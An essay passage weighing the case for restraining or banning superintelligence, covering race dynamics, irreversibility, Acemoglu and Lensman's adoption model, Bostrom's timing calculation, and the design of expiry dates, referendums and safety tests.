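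Trump's refusal should trouble anyone who thinks that restraint needs a public mandate. A president has more right to decide than a company's chief executive, and voters knew in 2024 that Trump favoured the AI industry. But they were choosing between candidates on many issues, and hardly anyone was voting on superintelligence. His refusal does partly fit what the public wants, since most Americans tell pollsters that the country must stay ahead of China.

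Those two wishes conflict only if China keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race, both pause. If they fear losing more, both race. Under some conditions in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would otherwise race. In that situation, racing doesn't show that a country prefers to race, just as staying on TikTok doesn't show that a student is glad it exists.

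Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, and they say the conditions for a pause currently look limited. The model treats each state as one person with one set of interests, so it can't show whether a government that races is doing what its citizens want.

### Irreversible steps and growing dependence

The best argument for favoring restraint when in doubt is that it keeps more choices open. A country that holds back can still develop superintelligence later, but one that develops it and loses control can't undo the decision. When people disagree and may change their minds, that is some reason to prefer restraint.

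Some of the steps toward superintelligence are also hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* explains that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained a dangerous model, it could delete its own copies, but it couldn't prove to a rival government that none remained. The paper rates both the release of such a model and the spread of better training methods as almost impossible to reverse, but it treats the influence of AI companies as reversible.

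Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who signed the statement, had earlier studied a milder form of restraint with Todd Lensman in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They modeled how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, if a disaster happens, some industries already using the technology can't switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more reason people have to think the technology is safe.

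A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this favours gradual adoption. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. A hospital system would gain 1 unit a year by adopting it but lose 25 if the disaster came while it was committed. Its expected loss in the first year is

0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 2.5

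which is more than the gain, so it should wait. Each year without a disaster cuts the odds that the technology is dangerous by a fifth. After seven such years the probability has fallen from 50 to about 17 percent, the expected loss is about 0.9, and the hospital should adopt. An advertising agency that would lose only 8 units can adopt at the start, because its expected loss is 0.8.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If the harm grows with the technology's power, being unable to abandon it does more damage over the years to come, and this can outweigh the larger gain today. Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they might cause.

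The chance to learn more about a technology's dangers by waiting is a better reason to try AI in advertising before hospitals than to ban superintelligence. Hospitals can learn by waiting because a disaster in advertising would reveal the danger and leave people alive to respond. People learn much less by waiting if nobody has built the technology, and nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Time alone won't reduce the uncertainty, but research on weaker systems could.

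*The Closing Window* warns that dependence on AI may weaken support for restraint. There is little sign of this so far in the United States, where AI use has spread quickly and a large majority still says AI is moving too fast. Support could still fall if people go from asking chatbots for recipes to depending on AI to run hospitals. People would give up less under a ban that let them keep the systems they already had.

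Using future dependence on AI as a reason to restrict it now is uncomfortable, because it implies that the public should bind itself before it comes to like the technology. Supporters can say that people may get stuck with AI as they do with a social media platform, so their later approval would count for little. But people might also approve because AI had cured their diseases. Some of Prohibition's backers changed their minds after living with the law, and people who live with advanced AI could also learn from the experience. Growing up under a ban would shape people's opinions, just as growing up with AI would.

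### What delay could cost people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread fear of uncontrolled AI, argues against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could stop ageing might save most of those who live to see it. In this paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now.

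His simplest calculation assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that with ageing under control they would have about 1,400. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, going ahead gives people more expected years of life whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97 percent.

That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, whereas the statement asks for a delay. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and safety research is reducing it. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Leaving aside the ordinary year of life that a delay allows, waiting a year gives people now alive a better chance of reaching the long future if the risk next year, q, satisfies

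0.9925 × (1 − q) > 0.8

The risk then has to fall from 20 percent to below 19.4 percent. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, a pause is worthwhile only while research is making good progress. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety progress, people caring less about distant years, and other complications. In many of them, the best course is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

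The same calculation gives different results for people of different ages. For a 20-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance of dying within the year, waiting is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk from AI by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying, it has to lower the risk by about 4 points. Even if both understood the facts perfectly and cared only about their own survival, they could still disagree about whether to pause.

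Bostrom's result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Superintelligence might not end ageing, and less dangerous AI might achieve much of the same medical progress during a pause. Tegmark wants to keep developing tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers find new drugs. Bostrom's calculation also gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet, who would never live if humanity went extinct.

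A calculation of expected years of life isn't evidence of what people want. Someone might refuse a 20 percent risk to her children's lives however many extra years of life the other 80 percent chance offered. But a poll about slowing AI covers only part of the choice if it doesn't mention that the respondent's mother might die because of the delay.

### Restraints that people could undo

A ban covering only superintelligence would take the least from people who like AI, because everyone could keep today's systems and companies could still build better tools for particular jobs. thezvi points out that many critics of the statement think superintelligence is years away, and if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development until then. But a ban meant only to prevent superintelligence may have to cover much more, because it may not be obvious when a system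 is dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, since the step from there to superintelligence may be short, so they propose a very low limit on training.

A ban with an expiry date ends by default when voters can't agree. Suppose 45 percent of voters want to lift a ban, 40 percent want to keep it and 15 percent have no opinion. Under the statement, the ban continues, because 45 percent is not strong buy-in. If the ban needed a majority to renew it, as the Swiss moratorium on GM crops does, it would end. An expiry date therefore protects future majorities much better. But companies that know the date can stockpile chips and prepare to start work as soon as the ban ends, and governments that expect a race to start then may begin early. If a dispute in parliament caused the ban to lapse and somebody used the gap to train a dangerous model, the damage would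 be hard to undo.

Regular votes on whether to continue a restriction would avoid the Swiss problem of a five-year ban lasting 25 years without another vote. They would also give a say to people who were too young to vote the first time. If a deliberative poll came before each vote, voters could see what a sample of the public thought after hearing the evidence. A vote could still fall just after an accident or a medical breakthrough, as Italy's nuclear referendums fell after Chernobyl and Fukushima. If one large country voted to leave an international agreement, it could end the restriction for everyone, including countries whose citizens had just voted to keep it.

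Before imposing a ban, governments could also publish the test a developer would have to pass to get it lifted. Tegmark mentions a rule requiring nuclear reactor designers to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. A figure like that would stop officials from inventing new demands each time a company met the old ones. Engineers can calculate that risk because they understand how reactors fail. *The Closing Window* says that no one can yet reliably measure whether an AI system is capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous, so a dangerous system might pass any test written today. Somebody would also have to choose the acceptable level of risk, and a safety test wouldn't measure whether the public wants a system that passes.

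Until such a test exists, governments could take the smaller steps that the paper recommends. They could track advanced chips, require companies to report what their systems can do, protect employees who speak out, and exchange information with rival states. These steps would not stop anyone from developing AI, but they would make a later decision to stop easier to carry out. They would also give governments more power to watch the industry, which Ball has reason to dislike, and they leave open who should decide when to use that power.
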